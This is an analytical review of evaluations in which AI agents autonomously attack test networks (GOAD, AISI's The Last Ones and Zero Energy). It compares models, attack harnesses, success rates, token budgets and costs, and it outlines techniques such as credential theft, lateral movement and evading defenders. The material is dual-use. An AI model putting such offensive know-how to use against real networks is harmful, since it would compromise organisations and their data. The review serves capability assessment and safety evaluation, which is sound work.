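Sceptics can still fault this test because a mistake in the range's router let the models reach internal systems directly, skipping the outer machines that AISI had meant them to capture first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models had unintentionally begun from "a position of assumed compromise." The result is therefore strong evidence about what the models can do inside a hardened network, but almost no evidence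 about whether they could have got in.

A model may also succeed on GOAD because its training data included the public walkthroughs. Even Happe and Cito's starting list of user names was inspired by a walkthrough, whose author had gathered similar names from the Internet Movie Database. This objection applies much less to AISI's private ranges. AISI also cut Zero Energy off from the internet, so the models could not search for hints during a run.

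The sceptics' strongest argument is the absence of defenders. An agent on an undefended range can set off alarms without consequence and try one idea after another, whereas a company's security team, if it is good, might stop the agent after its first noisy attempt. Haigh himself says that the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

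Epoch AI reports that some sceptics also point to the release of GPT-5.5, which matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of tests and was not followed by a catastrophe. This is weak evidence, because safeguards and monitoring on public models may stop people who could otherwise use them to do damage. Epoch AI itself concludes that the capabilities are not just hype.

### Where the three views are compatible

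Happe and Cito argue that a live network reveals more than a simplified one. A sceptic can accept that and still doubt that either resembles a real company's network. They acknowledge this difficulty and reply that GOAD is a standard environment for training penetration testers. That helps professionals interpret the results, but it doesn't show that GOAD is representative.

AISI and Bowley disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In its own account, AISI lists the missing defenders and defensive tools and says it cannot be sure the model could attack well-defended systems. Haigh goes further and holds both positions. In the same post, he warns companies to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and tells them not to read the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

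The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many real networks resemble the range, which test runs can't measure. Help Net Security reports that Haigh thinks the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. He bases this on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters, and gives no figure. His judgement relies on an assumption about companies as well as AISI's finding about models, and a sceptic could reject that assumption while accepting the test results.

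A test network can also differ from real networks in more than one way. Haigh thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, while AISI calls it unusual because it uses no cloud services. The average company may not be the right comparison either. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told Computing that attackers go where defences are weakest. If she is right, a bound that covers only weakly defended networks still covers those most likely to be attacked.

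### Four disputed points

The views part on four points that further evidence could help settle.

It is unclear how much of a score is due to the model and how much to its harness. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos completed a live-network test by the consultancy Booz Allen, and that a cheap harness then closed the gap. If other cases are similar, restricting access to the strongest model gives less protection than the ranking suggests, because someone could build a harness for a weaker one. Apparent improvement in models over time may also be partly due to better harnesses. Liu and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by reporting scores for named pairs of model and harness.

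People also disagree about what to count. A tester may record captured accounts, completed steps or control of the whole domain, and these measures can give very different impressions of the same run. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. CyberScoop conflated the two measures and wrote that the model had averaged 24 steps in three of the runs. One full takeover is enough for the lower-bound argument. A sceptic may reply that a takeover is only part of a crime. In Zero Energy, for instance, the models had to recover a single administrator's password hash, and the goal did not require them to steal research or disrupt the company.

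A third dispute is whether the agent already knew the solution or the test has become too easy. Happe and Cito searched their logs for passwords that the agent used before discovering them, and found none. This check would catch a remembered password, but not an agent that remembered only the general route and carried out each step in order. Such an agent would really have taken over GOAD, but its success would be poor evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar network.

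Saturation makes the trend across models harder to measure. Epoch AI found that many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview were close to their maximum scores, which hid a difference that newer tests revealed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. This result shows that the newer models crossed a threshold, but Zero Energy can no longer measure how far beyond it they are.

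Finally, defenders might change the result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security evaluation, gives reason to expect they would, since the model succeeded in all of its network attack exercises but only about half of its evasion exercises. The sceptical argument would lose its strongest support if agents kept taking over networks while a competent team tried to stop them. If alarms and quick responses stopped most runs, AISI's lower bound would still hold, but only for networks that nobody watches closely.

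## Results on GOAD and the share owed to the surrounding software

GOAD is the easiest test network for studying how much of a success is due to the model and how much to its harness, because people have attacked it with very different software. Happe and Cito's harness, Cochise, does little more than keep notes and pass on commands. Dos Santos's NeuroSploit gives the model written instructions for each technique. The vendor of a third system, NodeZero, does not say whether a language model chooses its attacks.

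### A planner that keeps notes

Cochise's planner chooses tasks for the executor and stores its notes in a task tree, a numbered outline of tasks and sub-tasks with each finding listed under the task that produced it.

In the first version, the executor had at most ten rounds of commands for each task. The harness deletes the executor's history after it reports back, so the next executor receives only what the planner passes on. Happe and Cito give two reasons for this design. A model that kept every command and reply would have to reread an ever longer record, which costs money, and a mistaken idea from one task could spoil the next. The drawback is that the agent loses any fact the planner leaves out of the outline. In the abstract of the journal version of their first study, they list incomplete transfer of information between planner and executor among the system's weaknesses.

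Small choices in a harness can affect the score. The ten-minute limit on commands probably did little to hurt the agent's results on this network because, according to Happe and Cito, GOAD's simulated users typically act about every five minutes. In an early test, the executor printed an entire list of common passwords and the harness passed it to the planner, which cost $10. The finished harness withholds very long outputs. Without that rule, a run on a fixed budget might have ended early and made the model look less capable than it was.

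### The first six runs

In January 2025, Happe and Cito ran Cochise on GOAD six times for up to two hours each, with OpenAI's o1 as planner and GPT-4o as executor. Their results now serve mainly as a baseline.

| Run | Accounts taken | Invalid commands | Cost | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 38.3% | $18.30 | $6.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 45.7% | $9.30 | $4.65 |
| 3 | 3 | 37.8% | $25.83 | $8.61 |
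| 4 | 1 | 31.9% | $35.68 | $35.68 |
| 5 | 1 | 27.5% | $16.89 | $16.89 |
| 6 | 1 | 34.7% | $32.93 | $32.93 |

The agent compromised five distinct accounts a total of 11 times, or about 1.8 accounts per run. On average, 35.9% of its commands were invalid, meaning they called a program that was not installed, left out a required setting or supplied an obviously malformed one. One password-guessing program failed in 94% of attempts because the model gave it malformed data.

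The three runs with the most invalid commands were also the only ones that compromised more than one account. Six runs are too few to show that errors correlate with success, but a high error rate evidently did not prevent it. Many mistakes produced an immediate error message and required only a retry. Mistakes that the program accepted were more harmful, because the failure looked like a network problem and could mislead the executor.

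Unlike a conventional scanner, the agent also opened files in shared folders, recognised a password inside a script and added it to its plan, and guessed passwords that fitted the theme of the user names. These abilities came from the model, since the harness contained no instructions on what a password in a script looks like.

The agent ended each run with an average of 6.5 promising leads still to follow in its outline, and it never used a stolen hash or ticket directly. The professional testers who reviewed the five-model study described below also recorded attacks that nearly succeeded, which Happe and Cito list in their replication report. In one case, an agent chose the right attack and server but named the wrong domain. In another, it listed accounts with passwords in their descriptions but did not notice the passwords. With a harness that checked such details, several of these attacks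 might have succeeded.

### What one account cost

Happe and Cito report an average cost of $17.47 per account, which is the mean of the costs per account in the six runs, shown in the last column of the table. Dividing the total cost of $138.93 by the total of 11 accounts gives $12.63 per account.

Averaging the cost per account over runs gives the three poor runs half the weight, while averaging over accounts gives them only 3/11. The poor runs compromised three accounts for $85.50, or $28.50 each. The three productive runs compromised eight for $53.43, or about $6.68 each.

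Someone budgeting for many runs needs the $12.63 figure, because it estimates total spending divided by total accounts. The $17.47 figure estimates the cost per account in a single run picked at random. It is a poor guide to a budget, and it can't be calculated if any run captures no accounts, because that would mean dividing by zero. Both figures count repeat captures of the same account. The 11 captures involved five different accounts, so each distinct account cost $27.79.

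The study compares these costs with the $100 to $300 per hour that testing companies charge. A two-hour run cost $23.16 on average, less than one hour at those rates. But the figures do not show that the agent was cheaper for the same work, because no human tester attacked GOAD for the study and clients do not pay testers by the account.

About 94% of the money went to o1, the planner. Happe and Cito also tried other models, which made it clearer whether o1 was worth the expense.

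### Five models in one harness

The journal version, published in August 2025, compares five model configurations in Cochise, with six runs each. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are ordinary language models. The other three configurations are Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, o1 paired with GPT-4o, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that Happe and Cito ran on a single graphics processor. Each of these three includes a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers.

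o1 paired with GPT-4o took an average of 1.83 accounts per run and Gemini-2.5-Flash took 0.83, while the models without reasoning averaged 0.33. Only Qwen3 lacked the necessary knowledge of penetration testing. DeepSeek-V3 was by far the cheapest at $0.26 per run, compared with $23.28 for the o1 pairing by a slightly revised count. Even if DeepSeek-V3 took only a third of an account per run, each account would cost less than a dollar.

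Because every model ran in the same harness, the differences must come from the models, or from how well each model suited a harness first tested with o1 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote the commands in both OpenAI configurations, and using o1 for planning raised the average from 0.33 to 1.83 accounts. GPT-4o's main obstacle was therefore deciding what to do next, even though more than a third of its commands were invalid.

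### Cochise with newer models

*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) presents the harness as a baseline for other researchers. The harness has 630 lines of code, and Happe and Cito count 3 to 15 times as many in the core of comparable systems. They ran two models on GOAD five times each.

| Model | Accounts per hour | Cost per hour | Cost per account | All three domains taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 15.77 ± 8.17 | $1.75 ± 1.03 | $0.11 ± 0.03 | 3 of 5 runs |
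| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.75 ± 20.13 | $21.35 ± 5.93 | $0.74 ± 0.25 | 3 of 5 runs |

Both models took over at least one domain in every run. Opus took over accounts 2.4 times as fast as the other model, but cost 12 times as much per hour and nearly 7 times as much per account. Each model took over the whole network in three of its five runs, but that is too few runs to tell whether they are equally good at it, because the 95% confidence interval for each success rate is about 15% to 95%.

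Happe and Cito again seem to have averaged the cost per account over runs, which gives more weight to runs that took few accounts. That would explain why they report $0.74 per account for Opus, when dividing its average hourly cost by its average number of accounts per hour gives about $0.57.

Agents took less than one account per hour in 2025 and 16 to 38 per hour in 2026. Part of that increase comes from the network, because an agent that copies a domain controller's database gains every account in the domain at once. The increase in accounts therefore exaggerates the gain in skill. Taking all three domains is still far more than the first study reported.

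The harness had also changed. In the 2026 version, the planner and executor can both write to a shared record of findings and captured accounts, which should reduce the loss of information between them. Happe and Cito nevertheless attribute the attack capability to the models because the harness is only 630 lines long. This is plausible, although that count excludes the security programs on the attacker's machine, which do much of the technical work. Running o1 and GPT-4o in the new harness would show how much of the improvement is due to the harness.

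### NodeZero's 14 minutes

The vendor Horizon3 (2025) reported a much faster result in an August 2025 press release. It announced that its testing product NodeZero was the first AI to solve GOAD fully, and that it had taken 14 minutes. The company claims that NodeZero is 50 times faster than expert testers, who it estimates need 12 to 16 hours.

The announcement defines "fully solve" only as complete domain compromise, and it gives neither the number of attempts nor the version of GOAD. Sunkavally, who works for Horizon3, has described how to run NodeZero on a patched copy of GOAD in Amazon's cloud, but the announcement does not say whether the 14-minute run used that set-up. The 14-minute figure is the company's own and is not supported by logs or an independent repetition.

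It is also unclear how much of NodeZero is a language model, because Horizon3 does not state whether one has any part in the product's decisions. The company calls NodeZero an AI and attributes its choice of routes to "graph-driven orchestration". In the same announcement, Horizon3 contrasts NodeZero with language models such as GPT-4o, which it says fail at attacks across several machines. This suggests that conventional software makes most of the decisions.

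If conventional software carried out most of the attack, a program with enough built-in knowledge of Active Directory can compromise the GOAD network with little help from a language model. This affects how to interpret every other GOAD score, because a model attached to such a program could appear to be a skilled attacker while contributing very little.

### NeuroSploit and its comparison without a harness

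NeuroSploit contains a great deal of such knowledge, including, for Active Directory, 22 sets of written instructions for individual techniques and seven for complete attack chains. Each set describes the method, the commands to expect and the points where the model must make a decision. The harness selects instructions based on what it finds in the network. If it detects a certificate server, for instance, it adds the instructions for certificates. It also requires the original program output as proof of each finding, has another model check the claim, and switches to a different route when a stage fails.

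In his 2026 study, dos Santos tested nine models in the NeuroSploit harness. He also tested three of them, all versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, without the harness but with the same security programs and starting account. In these tests, he gave the models a description of the network and a general instruction to test it. Coverage is the share of his 14 technique categories that a model demonstrated, and chain completion is the share of stages it completed across the seven chains.

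| Model | Coverage with NeuroSploit | Coverage unaided | Chain completion with NeuroSploit | Chain completion unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 100% | 53.6% | 100% | 25.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 39.3% | 97.2% | 14.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 96.4% | 21.4% | 91.7% | 8.6% |

The other six models also covered 96% to 100% of the techniques in NeuroSploit. GPT-6 Astra was the fastest, taking all three domains in 118 minutes, compared with 134 for Opus 4.8. Dos Santos concludes from these results that the critical missing component is harness design, not model capability.

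The measures favour NeuroSploit because its developer wrote the seven chains into it and then scored every agent on how many of their stages it completed. An unaided model that reaches the same goal by another route gets no credit. Without the harness, Opus 4.8 showed that it could copy secrets from a domain controller, which takes very high privileges in a domain, yet it scored only 25% on the chains. The 14 categories also measure breadth. One is detecting whether an intruder has left a way back in, which is useful in a report to a client but unnecessary for taking over a domain.

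Six of the nine models have no unaided result, so it is unclear how much NeuroSploit helped them. For the three Opus models, the experiment removes the instructions, route planning, proof requirements and second opinion all at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. If the second opinion on each finding comes from a different model, the score listed for Opus 4.6 may partly reflect that model's judgement.

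The paper is also inconsistent about basic facts. In one place dos Santos reports three runs per condition, and in another nine unaided runs per model. He counts 104 false findings in those 27 unaided runs, about four per run, but elsewhere gives seven to nine per run. He describes GOAD as version 2 but gives the version as 5.1.2 in his list of software. One table shows Opus 4.7 covering every technique, but a later passage lists one it missed. His unusual placement of the server "winterfell", mentioned earlier, also conflicts with the records of Happe and Cito.

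His copy of GOAD may not have been fully active. NeuroSploit did not use its interception instructions because it detected no suitable traffic. GOAD's simulated users are supposed to produce such traffic, and Cochise's agent collected hashes by intercepting it in 2025. The simulated users may not have been running, or the harness may not have listened for long enough.

For earlier results on GOAD, dos Santos relies on Happe and Cito's 2025 study but misreports which models they used. He lists GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, neither of which was among their five configurations. He does not consider the 2026 study, in which a small harness took over all three domains in most runs.

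The size of the gap is therefore doubtful, but the pattern across techniques is believable. Without NeuroSploit, the models succeeded at well-known attacks but never tried to attack certificate services or the trust between forests. He suggests this is because training data contains far more about the common attacks. A harness can help by pointing the model to the less common ones.

### Does the software create the capability?

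Whether a harness creates a capability or only reveals it depends on what the harness contributes. In Cochise, the model has to supply the knowledge of the attacks, choose among them and write the commands, while the harness helps it keep track of what it has done. In NeuroSploit, the model follows and adapts a written procedure.

Incalmo leaves even less to the model, which requests actions such as scanning a network or infecting a machine, while specialised agents turn the requests into commands. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to ...* (2025) reports that models with this help achieved at least some of the attack goals in nine of ten networks. Smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2 Flash achieved all the goals in five. Larger models without Incalmo failed entirely, according to Campus Technology's *Research* (2025), which concludes that the added layer mattered more than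 model size.

In *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a post on the site of the Austrian funding programme netidee, Happe takes this to mean that the models had the knowledge but lacked a suitable way to apply it. On this reading, Incalmo reveals a capability. But a model that asks for an infected machine and gets one has shown only that it can plan, not that it can infect the machine itself. The distinction matters a great deal for judging whether the model would be dangerous without Incalmo, though not for judging what a criminal could do with the two together.

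The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the 2026 version of Cochise, where Opus 4.7 took all three domains in three of five runs without a layer of ready-made actions. In dos Santos's study, the same model working unaided covered 39.3% of the techniques and did not take all three domains within the eight-hour limit. Its task should have been easier there, since dos Santos gave it a working account and a description of the network. The comparison is rough because the studies used different copies of GOAD and different measures. Still, it suggests that much of what the unaided model lacked was a way to keep track of a long attack, and that it did not need expert instructions for every technique.

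A small trial by Happe and Cito fits this explanation. They ran mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness designed for programming tasks, against GOAD. It carried out some initial attacks but did not achieve a multi-stage compromise, and they note that it has no mechanism for managing a long series of actions. They stress that they tested one model in one harness at one point in time. A newer model might keep track of the attack without help from the harness.

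Happe writes in the netidee post that PentestGPT, with its structured task list, scored 228% better than plain GPT-3.5. Since then, researchers have increasingly paired simpler harnesses with more capable models, and Happe and Cito expect tasks to need less and less supporting software. In programming, developers are already moving from specialised tools towards models that type commands. Happe considers it an open question whether penetration testing will do the same.

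For the strongest models on GOAD, the evidence favours the view that the harness mostly reveals what the model can already do. Smaller and older models depend more on the software, and with Incalmo the software performs part of the attack itself. An evaluator who tests a model only in a bare loop could therefore wrongly declare it incapable when a few hundred lines of note-keeping code would be enough for it to succeed.

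The distinction also affects what is safe to publish. Happe and Cito defend releasing Cochise by arguing that its attack capability comes from the models, whose providers can restrict access. This argument is weaker for NeuroSploit, which is also public but contains expert procedures that work with models from several companies. Dos Santos acknowledges that NeuroSploit lowers the skill an attacker needs, but argues that the techniques are already public and that his contribution is to coordinate and check them. In his own results, however, that coordination roughly doubled the coverage of his best unaided model.

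### An experiment that would separate the two

A factorial experiment, in which every model runs in every harness, could measure the contributions of the model and the harness separately. The study by dos Santos includes a small version, with three models in two conditions. But almost every score with NeuroSploit is close to the maximum, so a better model has little room to score higher.

A better design would use three models, for example an older one, a small current one and one of the strongest available. It would combine them with four harnesses that differ by one step at a time:

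- a bare loop in which the model issues commands and reads the output
- the same loop with a task tree and short-lived executors
- the same again, with written instructions for each technique
- a version in which the model requests actions and the software carries them out

All 12 combinations would attack the same revision of GOAD, reset before each run, with the same starting information and security programs. The token budget would have to include every token that planners, executors and checking models process, or a harness could gain an advantage by consulting more models. Researchers would check on the network itself that each domain had been captured, because dos Santos found that unaided models sometimes invented program output.

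Suppose the older model takes all three domains in 5% of runs in the bare loop and 45% with instructions, while the strongest model goes from 50% to 60%. The instructions would then be supplying knowledge that the older model lacks. If the older model instead went from 5% to 10% and the strongest from 30% to 75%, the same instructions would mainly help a model that already had most of the skill. Comparing only the average scores for each harness would miss this difference, so every combination of model and harness has to be tested.

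Researchers would need about 42 runs per combination, rather than five or six, to detect a difference between success rates of 30% and 60% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. Twelve combinations would take 504 runs, or six weeks on a single copy of GOAD at two hours per run, not counting resets. At the hourly costs in the 2026 Cochise study, 42 two-hour runs would cost about $150 with Gemini-3-Flash and $1,800 with Opus 4.7. The models are affordable, so the main constraint is time on the network, which researchers could shorten by running several copies in parallel.

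The experiment should also include runs with no language model. A simple program would choose among the available actions, either at random or by fixed rules, and the harness would carry them out as usual. If this program took over the network about as often as the models did, the software would account for most of the models' success. Horizon3 could provide a comparison by running NodeZero on the same network, publishing the logs, and stating which decisions, if any, a language model made.

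## Results on private and larger cyber ranges

The teams that tested agents on GOAD used different harnesses and different copies of the network, so their scores are hard to compare. AISI has run at least 13 models on a single private range, The Last Ones, most with the same budget of 100 million tokens per run, so its results are better evidence of progress from one model to the next.

### The Last Ones

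The Last Ones imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The agent starts without credentials and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move laterally to reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range's 32 steps.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation notes in a joint assessment with AISI that the range contains an intentional attack path (CAISI, 2026). GOAD has so many routes that an agent can often go around an obstacle. The steps of The Last Ones follow a sequence, so the number completed is a fairly good measure of how far an agent got.

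According to SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, AISI credits the security company with designing and building the ranges for AISI's research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps writes that its scenarios come from attacks its staff have carried out on clients' networks, and calls them its "greatest hits". This is good evidence that each technique works in practice, but weaker evidence that the whole network is typical, because such a collection leaves out the attacks that failed. SpecterOps also advertises its ranges by claiming that current models struggle with long attack chains, which no longer fits AISI's results.

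### From 16 steps to complete runs

The table combines AISI's April evaluation, The Decoder's report on GPT-5.5, the joint assessment, and two later AISI posts, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Model | Reported (2026) | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
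| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | Spring | about 22 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later report | May | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | July | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Claude Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps is raised by its three complete runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps. Its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps. By the same calculation, Kimi K3's nine failed runs averaged about 15. The two models' failed runs ended at fairly similar points, so most of the difference between their overall averages comes from the number of runs they completed.

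GPT-5.5's extra success in the later report could easily be chance, since there were only ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview's increase from three successes to six has a clearer cause, because AISI had received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). Luck may have contributed too, but the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. AISI concludes that capability can jump without a new model release. Reports therefore have to give the checkpoint as well as the model's name, much as they have to give the network's revision for GOAD results.

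Kimi K3 is a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, which released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights later that month. It completed the range about 100 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed the range. Kimi K3 is much less reliable than the leading US models, but CAISI draws the same conclusion about its ability to attack weakly defended networks as AISI drew about Claude Mythos Preview in April.

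The same assessment tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into full control over what the program runs, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. A model can thus complete The Last Ones without being able to write the most difficult kind of browser exploit, so a low score on exploit writing is not enough to call a model safe. One would expect this gap between the two tests if attacking a weakly defended company depends mostly on finding and combining credentials and mistakes.

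Short tasks can also make a model look stronger than it is over a whole attack. On AISI's separate cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro equalled Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many separate tasks. When a model stalls on a range, AISI also cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going.

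### Why a score needs its token budget

A longer attack needs a larger token budget, because the output of every command counts towards it. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the minimum number of tokens any agent used to solve a task rises with the time a skilled human would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. The relationship is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so if an hour's work takes two million tokens, 20 hours' work would take about 16 to 40 million.

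The results on The Last Ones fit this estimate, since no model completed the range until AISI gave it a budget of at least 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, no model would have completed it, and Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 would have differed only in the number of steps they completed.

How an evaluator divides the tokens among runs also matters. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as many as one run of 100 million, but none of the ten could have reached the end of The Last Ones. On a short task, the ten runs might be better, because a fresh start gets the agent away from an early mistake.

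The token budget can change how models rank. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. If AISI had stopped every run at the number of tokens GLM-5.2 needed to reach step 7, GLM-5.2 would have ranked first.

Extra tokens bring diminishing returns. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its separate cyber tasks. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. The first doubling would use 2 million extra tokens per attempt, while doubling from 50 million would use 50 million more.

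An agent can only benefit from a large token budget if its harness keeps a long history usable. AISI used a compaction tool, which let the models keep track of more history within the fixed amount of text they can read at once. Cochise's task tree serves a similar purpose. AISI compared models with the same type of harness and found that newer ones gained more from extra tokens. This suggests that much of the ability to use them comes from the model, though AISI could not say precisely how much.

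The token limit affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI's published doubling times come from the separate tasks, because two ranges were too few to calculate a trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task that models could complete with 80% reliability doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months. Both estimates used a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year. An increase of that size would, for example, shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

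More tokens do not help on every task. On a health benchmark, every model's score stopped rising within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. Network attacks provide a lot of this feedback, since an agent can try a password and see whether it opens an account.

An attacker may care most about the cost per success, which Irregular calculates as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $85 per run, a model that finished three runs in ten would cost about $283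 per success, and one that finished six would cost about $142.

An attacker could buy 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If 1% of them succeeded, each success would cost $119 on average, less than with Opus, the better model. But DeepSeek V4-Pro's average run did not come close to finishing, and more runs won't help if its true success rate is zero. Ten runs are too few to tell whether that rate is zero or 1%.

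### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower, the industrial range, has 7 steps, but models completed the 32 steps of The Last Ones first. Step counts are a poor way to compare the difficulty of two ranges because each range's designers decide how much work counts as one step.

GPT-5.5 failed in the ordinary office-network sections, as the first version of Claude Mythos Preview had. Neither model reached the industrial equipment, so these results do not measure their ability to attack it.

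The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so it can carry out the industrial part, but it is still unclear how reliably. Its success rate once it reached the equipment could be anywhere from 30%, if all ten attempts got past the office network, to 100%, if only three did. Reporting how many attempts reached the industrial part would make it possible to calculate this rate.

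### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built a series of harder ranges. The hardest is Zero Energy, and AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has no planted attack route. Its three Active Directory forests serve corporate systems, management and research, so the results are directly relevant to Windows networks.

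Several protections make the usual ways of stealing credentials harder. According to Help Net Security, administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work, which keeps their hashes and tickets off ordinary servers. The network also signs or encrypts internal traffic and runs endpoint protection, software that looks for attacks on each machine. The agent starts without domain credentials and targets the research domain.

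Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and the newer one was much faster. According to Mathur, an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI allows for The Last Ones. A better model can thus complete a harder attack within a token budget on which earlier models often failed an easier one. The rule that longer tasks need more tokens describes a particular generation of models, and AISI expects the rule may change as models improve.

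On this range, the agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which required knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI reports that it had not seen such behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. The range itself may partly explain the change, because an agent has little need for original research when the designers have planted a known weakness. But GPT-5.6 Sol needed to do the same kind of research on Zero Energy and failed every time, so the newer models must also be better at it.

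The step up from The Last Ones to Zero Energy is hard to quantify because AISI reports Zero Energy results only for three OpenAI models, though it expects to test other companies' models. Infosecurity Magazine describes the two Astra models as far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That is plausible, but the models attacked different networks, so checking it would require testing Claude Mythos Preview on Zero Energy.

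The router mistake also made the attack shorter than AISI had planned. In the next version, AISI intends to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. AISI could then measure what a model can do after entry even if the model fails to get in from outside, which was not possible with Cooling Tower.

### Short exercises and long scenarios

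Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with its developer, OpenAI, and thanks the company for its commitment to testing. The evaluation is therefore less independent than AISI's, although some of its results reflect poorly on a product's safety.

In Irregular's short network-attack exercises, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100%, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was much larger on Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol on none. One possible explanation is that small error rates add up over a long attack. An agent that succeeded at each of 32 steps 94% of the time, with no retries, would complete all of them only about 14% of the time (0.94³² ≈ 0.14). Another possible explanation is that Zero Energy requires research that the short exercises do not.

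The difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is larger in CyScenarioBench than in short exercises. CyScenarioBench is Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, which require an agent to plan, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and solved nine of the scenarios at least once, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%.

Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This does not contradict AISI, which calls Zero Energy a hardened network, because the two organisations tested different things. Irregular's hardest challenges are attacks on current commercial software and devices, and neither model solved any of them at the highest level of difficulty. Zero Energy is a whole network, where an agent can exploit how well-protected parts fit together, so even a company that buys secure products can end up with an insecure network.

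### Eight open ranges

GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in up to three runs out of ten and captured less than a third of the targets in AgentCyberRange, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. The benchmark's eight ranges are each about the size of The Last Ones, with 15 to 23 internal machines. Of the 156 machines in total, 43 lie on an attack chain and the rest are decoys. All of them run in containers, which are isolated environments that share a computer's operating system. Liu and colleagues state that they do not test attacks on Windows domains, so their results concern movement through networks in general.

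Without hints, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's harness Codex captured an average of 31.7% of the targets per attempt. This was by far the best result.

| Model and harness | Average over three attempts | Captured at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max with Qwen Code | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 12.2% | 19.5% |
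| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 with Kimi Code | 5.7% | 12.2% |

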